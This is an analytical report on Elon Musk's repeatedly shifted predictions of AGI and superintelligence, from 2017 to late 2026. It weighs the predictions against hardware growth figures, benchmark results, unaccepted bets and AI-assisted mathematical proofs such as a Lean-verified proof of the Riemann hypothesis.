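# Elon Musk's predictions of imminent AGI and of software companies run only by AI

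## Who makes the predictions, and how a dated prediction is judged

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. He also founded xAI, which makes the Grok language models. Since 2024 he has several times predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by a near date, and he has moved the date as it approached. In August 2025 he announced Macrohard, a planned software company run only by AI. His forecasts about self-driving Teslas go back further, to 2014.

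### The companies

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, the last of whom left in March 2026. The company released its first Grok model in November 2023. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022.

In January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock, according to a shareholder update quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Some Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk, alleging that he had breached his duty to them by founding xAI. Two months before the deal, shareholders had voted on a non-binding proposal to authorise such an investment. The business site Storyboard18 reported about 1.06 billion votes for it and 916.3 million against, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against. Musk later described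 Macrohard as a joint project of xAI and Tesla that came out of the investment agreement, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June. It raised about $75 billion by selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each, making this the largest initial public offering in history, according to WXXI News' *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026). The AI business, still best known as xAI, was renamed SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*.

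### Why his dates get attention

Musk decides what one of the AI laboratories will do next, while an outside forecaster has to guess. SpaceX has two classes of share, one with a single vote and one with ten, and he owns enough of the second class to outvote all other shareholders combined. He held 85.1 percent of the votes before the listing (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026) and about 82.4 percent after it (Avcioglu, *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO*, 2026). SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, that he would be able to control any matter that needs their approval.

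Musk also controls a great deal of computing power. xAI trains its models at Colossus, a group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has enough capacity to rent some out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with xAI, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. This matters because Musk bases his forecasts on computing hardware. In April 2024 he based his dates on the amount of AI computing equipment coming into service, which he thought was growing at least tenfold a year. He buys this equipment on a scale that few other forecasters can observe from the inside.

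Musk posts forecasts on a network he owns, where one from 31 August 2026 had 1.54 million views within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that most news outlets repeat such forecasts without examining Musk's track record. He also thinks the forecasts err in the direction that helps the share prices of Musk's companies.

The financial interest is large. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the offering depended more on expectations of growth than on the existing business. The research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of what buyers paid in June. Much of the difference is a bet on the future, including AI, and an early date for powerful AI makes that bet look better. But Musk would have the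 same interest even if his dates were right. His position gives him both unusual knowledge and an unusual reason to be optimistic. To tell which has more influence on a given date, one has to compare his past dates with what happened.

### AGI, and three claims that need three tests

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) defines it more loosely, as AI able to perform "a wide range" of such tasks at a level comparable to humans, and adds that researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Musk has defined it much more strictly, as AI smarter than the smartest human. This is close to what researchers call superintelligence, which The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* describes as a system that outperforms humans in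 essentially all aspects of thinking. A system could therefore count as AGI under the loosest definition but fall well short of Musk's.

The terms have become even less precise since President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring US federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". Musk renamed his company to match. When he uses the phrase now, he may mean a level of ability or AI in general.

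An exchange in November 2026 shows why a claim of superintelligence is hard to judge without a shared test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. Musk responded on 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up all other technology. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify the model he meant or offer specific evidence. A day later the proof was still unchecked, according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that it was a strange kind of superintelligence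 that could not yet drive a car everywhere. Musk was pointing to one extraordinary feat and LeCun to an ordinary skill that is still missing, so neither observation refutes the other.

Musk's dated forecasts contain three separate claims, and people often run them together.

The first prediction is that AI will be smarter than any one human. In April 2024 Musk expected this "probably around the end of next year". Testing it means comparing a system with individual people, and the result depends on how one measures "smarter". One way is to give both a broad set of tasks and compare total scores, so that brilliance at mathematics can make up for weakness elsewhere. A stricter way is to compare the system with each person at what that person does best, such as novelists at novels and engineers at engineering. A system might pass the first test years before the stricter one. Marcus leans towards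 the stricter reading when he objects that the best people can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

The second claim dates from the post of 31 August 2026, in which Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Because "anything" has no exceptions, a single digital task that skilled people still do better would make the claim false, however well AI performs at the rest, so total scores cannot be used to judge it. The words in brackets exclude plumbing and humanoid robots. Figures on employment or productivity would not decide the matter either, because Musk wrote that AI will be *able* to do these things, and a capability can exist before many firms use it. He left open whether "superhuman" means better than a typical professional or better than the best one alive.

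Anyone who judges the forecast in January 2028 should use the wording of Musk's post, because small changes can make the prediction easier to fulfil. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* summarised the post as a prediction that AI would "match or exceed human abilities across nearly all digital work categories". Under that version, AI would only have to match humans, and could fall short in a few categories. The summary also lists coding, legal work and design, none of which Musk mentioned in the post.

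The third claim is that AI will surpass all humans combined. In April 2024 Musk predicted that the total "sentient compute" of AI "will probably exceed all humans in 5 years". Taken literally, this is a claim about quantity, and testing it means comparing the total computation of the world's AI hardware with that of all human brains. That requires a figure for how much computation one brain performs. There is no agreed figure, and the choice changes the date. Suppose that two researchers' figures differ by a factor of 1,000, and that hardware grows tenfold every nine months, a rate Musk gave in the same remarks. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold steps, so their dates would be 27 months apart even if they agreed on how much AI hardware exists. If the claim is instead about ability, AI would have to achieve more than all of humanity working together, and nobody has a way to test that.

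The claims can also come true separately. Enough mediocre systems on enough hardware could satisfy the third claim even if no single system satisfied the first, while one brilliant but very expensive system could satisfy only the first.

### Judging a dated prediction

Suppose a builder tells a family on 1 March that their new kitchen will probably be ready by 1 June. He has made a claim (the kitchen will be ready), set a deadline and indicated his confidence with the word "probably". He has not given a resolution criterion, the observable fact that decides whether the prediction came true. "Ready" could mean that the cupboards are on the wall or that the oven works. The family and the builder should settle this in March, for example by agreeing that the kitchen is ready when the family has cooked a meal in it using the new oven and sink.

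If they cannot cook that meal by 1 June, the prediction is a miss. If they first cook it on 1 September, the prediction becomes a late fulfilment. The work took six months instead of the three the builder predicted, so the delay ratio is 2. If the sink works on 1 June but the oven is still in its box, the prediction is a partial fulfilment, and a fair record should include which part is missing. A fulfilment can be both late and partial. If the kitchen is still unfinished on 2 June, the family cannot yet know whether it will be finished late or never. They can calculate only a minimum for the delay ratio, which rises each day the kitchen remains unfinished.

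The builder might say in May that September now looks more realistic. That is a second prediction with its own deadline, and it does not replace the first. If he points to a microwave on the worktop on 1 June and calls the kitchen ready, he has changed the criterion. This is why the person who made a prediction should not be its only judge.

His "probably" also matters. If he is right 70 percent of the time when he uses the word, three kitchens in ten will be late, so one late kitchen is weak evidence against him. Four in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is 0.3 to the fourth power, or about 0.8 percent, if the jobs are independent. Successive predicted dates for the same event are not independent, because one mistaken assumption about the speed of progress can make all of them wrong. Four misses on a single event are therefore weaker evidence against a forecaster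 than four misses on unrelated events.

Musk's AI forecasts usually have a clear enough deadline. In April 2024, "around the end of next year" meant roughly the end of December 2025. "In 5 years" meant the spring of 2029. The deadline for his August 2026 post is 31 December 2027. His confidence varies. He called the first date "my guess" and hedged it with "probably", but he did not hedge the 2026 post.

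None of the three statements comes with a resolution criterion. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet on the 2024 forecast and another on the 2026 one, and says he got no reply. A bet would have required them to write down a criterion for deciding who won. Marcus had already taken a step towards one at the end of 2024, when he proposed ten sample challenges for AI to Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Ordinary people could meet some of these challenges, while others would take exceptional people. Such a list can be too hard or too easy, but both sides can inspect it before the deadline. Without a list, whoever judges the forecast has to choose a test after seeing the outcome. The best safeguard is to try more than one reasonable reading of the forecast and see whether the result changes.

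### Levels of driving automation

Self-driving cars do have an agreed scale. SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human within set limits, such as one part of a city, and a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive. LeCun's complaint in November was about Level 5. One of the users who objected that driverless cars already carry paying customers was describing something nearer Level 4, so both could be right. For Tesla's promises, the important distinction is between supervised and unsupervised driving. Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software to car owners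 as "Supervised", meaning that the driver must pay attention throughout. Driving is unsupervised only when no human has the job of watching the road and taking over, whether in the car or at a remote screen, so an empty driver's seat isn't enough to prove it.

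## The prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Musk had been giving dates for human-level AI for almost seven years before he named the end of 2025. In 2016, a team from Oxford and Yale polled hundreds of academics and industry leaders, whose answers pointed to 2060 as the year by which AI could do any task at least as well as humans. Musk gave his first forecast in response, writing on Twitter on 6 June 2017, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo" (reproduced in Chirinos, 2022, *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future*). He thought the 2060 forecast assumed linear progress, when progress was actually exponential.

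Three years later, in July 2020, Musk made a much stronger prediction with a much earlier date. He told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, as The Independent reported. He expected things to get "unstable or weird" by then, but not disastrous, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020). At the end of May 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Two critics, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and Gary Marcus, paraphrase him this way in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022).

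In November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Sorkin noted that Musk had admitted to overstating how quickly things happen, then asked him how far away AGI was. Musk answered "less than three years", according to Rev's transcript (2023).

| Date of statement | What Musk predicted | Predicted date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
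| June 2017 | AI at least as good as humans at any task | 2030 to 2040 | About 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Before the end of July 2025 | Under 5 years |
| May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 | About 7 years |
| November 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Before the end of November 2026 | Under 3 years |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | At most 22 months |
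| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | About 21 months |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | At most 20 months |

The predicted date came forward to 2025, went back to 2029, and came forward again to 2026 and then 2025. Some of these changes may be a matter of wording, because a person who expects AGI in 2026 can truthfully say that it will arrive by 2029. Musk was also describing different things in similar terms. "Vastly smarter than humans" is a higher bar than the survey's "as well or better".

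Of these predictions, only the DealBook answer came with examples. Musk spoke of AI that could write as good a novel as J. K. Rowling, discover new physics or invent new technology. Whether he was right depends on how one reads that list. Since he joined the examples with "or", a system that invented one useful device might pass even if its novels were poor. But he offered them as illustrations of being smarter than the smartest human "at anything", and on that reading AI would need to do all three. The three years ran out at the end of November 2026, a week after he announced that superintelligence had arrived.

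### What Musk said in 2024

Musk first made the end-of-2025 forecast in a post in March 2024. He wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024).

He repeated it on 8 April in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024). When Tangen later asked when "proper AGI" would come, Musk gave a wider range. If AGI meant AI smarter than the smartest human, he said, it was "probably next year, within two years", according to South China Morning Post's *Tesla’s Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* (2024). On the loosest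 reading, that put the deadline at April 2026.

In the same answer, according to a transcript on Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024), Musk described a "pretty big leap" from AGI to AI that is smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers. He thought such AI was probably five years away. His claim about all of humanity was therefore partly about ability, although a few minutes earlier he had put it in terms of total computation.

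In May, Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, asked on X how long it would be until AGI. Musk replied "Next year", without the "probably" or "around" he had used earlier.

Musk's prediction was early even compared with those of other people who expected AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had said AGI could arrive by 2030. His co-founder Shane Legg gave it a 50-50 chance by 2028, and other experts thought 2027 was possible, according to Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be “Smarter*.

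### The hardware argument

Musk based his date on the growth of AI hardware, which he told Tangen was at least tenfold a year and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. He also cited "many software breakthroughs". Five months earlier he had made a vaguer version of the argument to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, saying that AI itself was growing "in capability by perhaps five or tenfold per year", as quoted by Fortune (2023). Capability has no unit and can't be counted as chips can, so no one could check that figure.

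The best counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI hardware. It estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 23 months, not the nine Musk gave. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added worldwide each quarter had only doubled about every nine months since 2024.

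Musk may have been looking at the previous year, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. New capacity grew faster then, by roughly 6 times a year according to Epoch AI. That is still well short of ten, and growth was already slowing when he made his projection.

Total hardware is arguably the wrong measure, because the most advanced models come from a few companies that expand faster than the rest of the world, and the figures for those companies are somewhat more favorable to Musk's prediction. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI lists the training run for Musk's own Grok 4 as the largest known. Individual machines grew more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*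 (2025), which used data on more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months.

Small differences in annual growth become large over the 21 months between the interview and the end of 2025. The last column of the table applies each annual rate to that period.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware, if tenfold every six months (Musk) | 100 times | About 3,200 times |
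| AI hardware, if tenfold every nine months (Musk) | 22 times | About 215 times |
| AI hardware, if tenfold every year (Musk) | 10 times | About 56 times |
| Computation used to train leading language models (Epoch AI) | 5 times | About 17 times |
| OpenAI's computing power (Epoch AI) | 4 times | About 11 times |
| All AI chips worldwide (Epoch AI) | 3.3 times | About 8 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2.5 times | About 5 times |

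Musk's most cautious figure implies about seven times as much hardware by the end of 2025 as the measured worldwide rate does, and his nine-month figure implies about 27 times as much.

### Why more computing power does not fix a date

Even if Musk had been right about hardware growth, he would also have needed to know how much hardware an AI smarter than any human requires to predict a date, and he never gave a figure. If it required 100 times what existed in April 2024, Musk's rate of tenfold growth every nine months would have provided enough by October 2025, before his deadline, but the measured worldwide rate would take until early 2028. If it required 10,000 times as much, Musk's rate would have taken until April 2027, and the measured rate would take until the end of 2031. It is also possible that no amount of hardware is enough without new methods. Nobody knew the right figure in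 2024, so nobody could predict the year from the growth rate alone.

The world's AI chips are also spread among many companies, which use a large share of them to serve customers, so they do not all work on one model. By January 2026 the worldwide total exceeded 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Musk had told Tangen that training Grok 3 would take 100,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of that total. Growth in the world's hardware is a reasonable guide to his claim about the combined computation of all AI, but a poor guide to how smart the best single model will be.

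Musk listed several things that could slow progress. In 2023 there had not been enough chips. In 2024 the shortage was moving to voltage transformers, and within a year or two he expected electricity to be the limit. He also described a "data problem". Language models learn from text, and all the books ever written do not contain enough of it, so developers would have to use video or AI-generated data. He did not say how long any of these would delay progress or change his date to allow for them.

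Software progress is the strongest part of Musk's argument. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Gains that large could make up for slower hardware growth. But this figure measures how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, not how soon AI will gain new ones. The range is also far too wide to support a forecast accurate to within a year.

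The Irish Times reported that Musk's forecast depended on there being enough electricity and hardware, so a defender could argue that it lapsed if hardware grew more slowly than he expected. His own words don't support this defense very well, because he described tenfold growth as already happening and gave it as his reason for the date. Being wrong about that growth would explain the error but not excuse it. His "Next year" in May had no condition.

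### The bets

Musk's critics tried to get him to put money on his dates. On 31 May 2022, soon after his forecast of AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis of New York University he drew up five tasks, and AI would have to manage at least three of them to count as AGI:

- watch films and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations
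- read novels and reliably answer questions about them that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without simply joining up existing code
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify

Wadhwa matched the stake within hours, and other experts raised the total to $500,000. The writer Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website. Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published their account on 3 June.

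The terms were fairly generous to Musk. Plenty of ordinary people can follow a film or discuss a novel, and because three tasks were enough, AI could win without the cooking task, which also requires a robot. A system could meet these terms and still be far from smarter than the smartest human. The bet concerned 2029, so it would still be open if Musk had accepted.

Musk also did not answer Marcus's million-dollar offer of 2024, even after a further offer raised the stake to $10 million. Wadhwa and Marcus had argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit he was guessing. But he could have sincerely believed his prediction and still ignored the offer. They themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk, so he had little to gain by winning and would have looked foolish if he lost.

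### What AI could do in December 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks are mostly in software, one of the fields in which AI is strongest. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, would fail about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80 percent success rate, its time horizon was only 27 minutes. The first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, but even at the top of that range the model would fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

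ARC-AGI-2 is a test made up of visual puzzles. The solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so knowing a lot of facts is little help. In December 2025 the best score that the test's organisers had verified was about 54 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. That was slightly below the average of about 60 percent among people who tried the puzzles, whereas Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

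There is a serious case that Musk was nearly right. Leading models scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, and within nine months they had covered most of the distance to the average human score. By then a single model could write working programs, discuss medicine and law, and translate between dozens of languages, which no one person can do. Judged by total scores, the best models of late 2025 were arguably close to what he predicted. Musk had also said "probably" and "around", and had mentioned two years as well as one. A forecaster who trusted him would have been much better prepared for 2025 than one who trusted the survey's estimate of 2060.

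Breadth of knowledge is a weak defence of the prediction, because GPT-4 could already recall more facts in more fields than any human when Musk spoke to Tangen in April 2024. By that standard, his prediction had come true before he made it. He must have been predicting something that AI could not yet do, and the obvious candidates are completing long pieces of work and solving unfamiliar problems. AI had improved greatly at both by December 2025, but a skilled professional was still more reliable on long pieces of work, and an average person was still slightly better at unfamiliar problems. AI was further from passing the stricter test of outperforming each person in their own speciality.

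Musk did not claim success either, and he still placed AGI in the future. A few weeks before the deadline, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) cited a Business Insider report that he had told xAI's staff the company might reach AGI within the next couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026.

The prediction had therefore not come true by 31 December 2025, though it may turn out to be merely late. If Musk was right when he announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, it took about 31 months instead of the 21 he predicted, a delay ratio of 1.5. Otherwise, the ratio is already higher and still rising.

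## The predictions for 2026, and their move to 2027 and 2028

Before the 2025 deadline passed, Musk reportedly told xAI's staff that AGI might come as soon as 2026. That account is second-hand, and when Gizmodo asked xAI about it, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Within weeks, Musk was making the same prediction in public.

### From "this year" to 2028

In January 2026 Musk appeared on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He said that AGI would arrive that year, according to Fortune, and added, "I'm confident that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined".

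His reasoning had changed somewhat since 2024. Besides computers and budgets, he now cited "intelligence density", the amount of ability a model has per gigabyte of its file. He thought this could be about a hundred times higher than in current models, and he expected AI to improve roughly tenfold a year for the foreseeable future. He had given the same tenfold figure for hardware in 2024, but AI improvement has no agreed unit. He again did not say how much improvement AGI would require.

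At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he said AI would be smarter than any human "by the end of this year", and no later than the following year. He said it would be smarter than all of humanity in 2030 or 2031. The first prediction is the most useful of his 2026 forecasts to judge, because it gives both an expected date and a latest date.

His next statements were less precise. In late March someone posted a video claiming that humanity had three years left. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Musk replied that about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence. Ratnam (2026) reported that in June he told Diamandis on X that AI would probably surpass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years.

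In July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that it would take about five years this time, but press accounts disagree about what he was predicting. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava (2026) reported him as saying that AI would exceed the total intelligence of humanity, including its knowledge and culture. The Chinese journalist Zhao (赵), in *马斯克最新访谈*, reported only that he said AI might surpass humans. Népszava's version is more likely to be right, since it matches what he had written in June.

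Musk made the forecast about digital work on 31 August, in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. In September he responded to François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles and had suggested that science would depend more and more on computing. Musk predicted that AI would outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported the forecast.

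| Date of statement | Setting | What Musk predicted | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Talk to xAI staff | xAI reaches AGI | Within a couple of years, perhaps 2026 |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | AGI | 2026 |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | AI exceeds all humans combined | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
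| January 2026 | Davos | AI smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 |
| March 2026 | Reply on social media | AI surpasses human intelligence | About March 2029 |
| June 2026 | Reply on X | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | AI exceeds humanity's total intelligence | About mid-2031 |
| August 2026 | Reply on X | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
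| September 2026 | Response to Chollet | AI outperforms humans in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

### Which statements conflict

Musk's 2026 forecasts of when AI will overtake humanity as a whole all fall around 2030 or 2031, later than he had previously predicted. In April 2024 he expected it in five years, which meant 2029. In July 2026, 27 months later, he still expected it in about five years, which moved the date to around 2031.

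The March reply is ambiguous. If "human intelligence" meant an individual's, Musk had moved his date from 2026 or 2027 to 2029 in two months, and by August he had moved it back again. If he meant humanity's as a whole, as the video suggests, 2029 is only a year or two earlier than his other dates. Three years from March 2026 is March 2029, though Gizchina thought the reply fitted neatly with his forecast of AGI around 2026. A casual reply to a stranger's video is weak evidence of what he believes, and it would be unfair to accuse him of inconsistency on that basis.

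Marcus saw no real difference between the August post and the April 2024 prediction, and wrote that Musk had just "quietly" moved the date from 2025 to 2027. He is partly right. But a person can, without contradiction, expect AI to beat every individual on total scores in 2026 and to beat people at every digital task a year later, since the second is much harder. On that reading, Musk added a new prediction in August without withdrawing the old one.

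But Musk's own definition makes this defence difficult. At the DealBook Summit in 2023, he spoke of AI smarter than the smartest human "at anything". Such an AI could do any digital task better than people, so the claims for 2026 and 2027 would be nearly the same. His latest date would then have moved from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 in eight months. Musk has not said which reading he intends, and he did not withdraw the Davos date when he gave the later ones.

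### The claim that superintelligence has arrived

When Musk talked about superintelligence in the autumn, he mostly discussed its effects. On 20 October, in a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he argued that humans could not stay in control of an AI a million times more intelligent than they are. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), also reports his estimate that language models without robots would raise world output by only about 20 to 30 percent.

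He gave the investor Ron Baron the same range on 7 November and said superintelligence might roughly double office workers' productivity, according to Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ*. That figure is surprisingly modest, because if AI could do anything digital better than people, most office workers would have little work left. Perhaps Musk was describing an earlier stage, or assuming that firms would adopt the technology slowly.

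Three days later, Musk was asked on X how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months, in early 2027. Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before he wrote this. Another company's AI could still fulfil the Davos forecast, but Musk did not expect xAI to catch up with Opus 5.5, a September model, before the end of the year, which left little of the hope he had reportedly given his staff.

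After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Musk described the proof on 21 November as a feat of superintelligence, according to El Cronista. The next day he declared that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. If he was right, his September forecast came true more than a year early.

His other remarks suggest he didn't mean it so literally. On the same day he wrote that SpaceX had landed a spacecraft without AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future", as Giella reported. Later that month he wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity", according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. In an interview with Tablet Magazine published on 1 December, he said superintelligence is "going to seem probably somewhat godlike", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling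 Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026).

These statements are compatible if "superintelligence" covers two stages, with AI outdoing people first at something extremely hard and later at everything. The proof is evidence that AI may have reached the first stage, and the September forecast is about the second.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Levent Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. The proof is far too long for anyone to check by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the person or the AI that wrote it.

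Giella described the proof as unchecked on 23 November, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had already certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had previously written it in Mathlib, not an easier statement that looks similar. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. An error is still conceivable, but it would have to escape all these checks.

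The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as open, and mathematicians have yet to work out what ideas the proof contains. That affects how much they have learned from it, but gives no reason to doubt that the result is true.

Claude's share of the credit is less clear. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work throughout. Alpöge described a larger role for Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

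Both accounts can be true if Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did work he could not have done alone. The result supports Musk's claim more strongly if Claude could have succeeded with an ordinary mathematician, or with nobody, because it would then have done something that no human had managed in 167 years. If the result depended on Alpöge's judgement, the two achieved it together, and it is weaker evidence that AI alone is smarter than any human. It would help to settle this if someone else tried to get a comparable proof from the same model.

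Marcus also compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else. He considered the proof inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages. That criticism is now weaker. Luke Sernau and others cut the proof to about 76,000 lines of code, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, and the short version has also passed independent checks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). His point about generality remains stronger, because Claude and Alpöge used Lean to check whether each step worked, and medicine and business have no equivalent.

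The other results of that month are less secure:

- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which mathematicians had conjectured since 1979. Lean accepted both. Anthropic's paper admits that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the claims in ordinary mathematical language, which is the step the Lean community checked so carefully for the Riemann hypothesis.
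- Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page theory of quantum gravity. Physicists have not verified it and some dispute it.
- The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result more an answer in principle than in practice.

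A person worked alongside the model in both physics projects, and VentureBeat concludes that human researchers still set the agenda and interpret the AI's output.

Benchmark scores also rose quickly. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of the original FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

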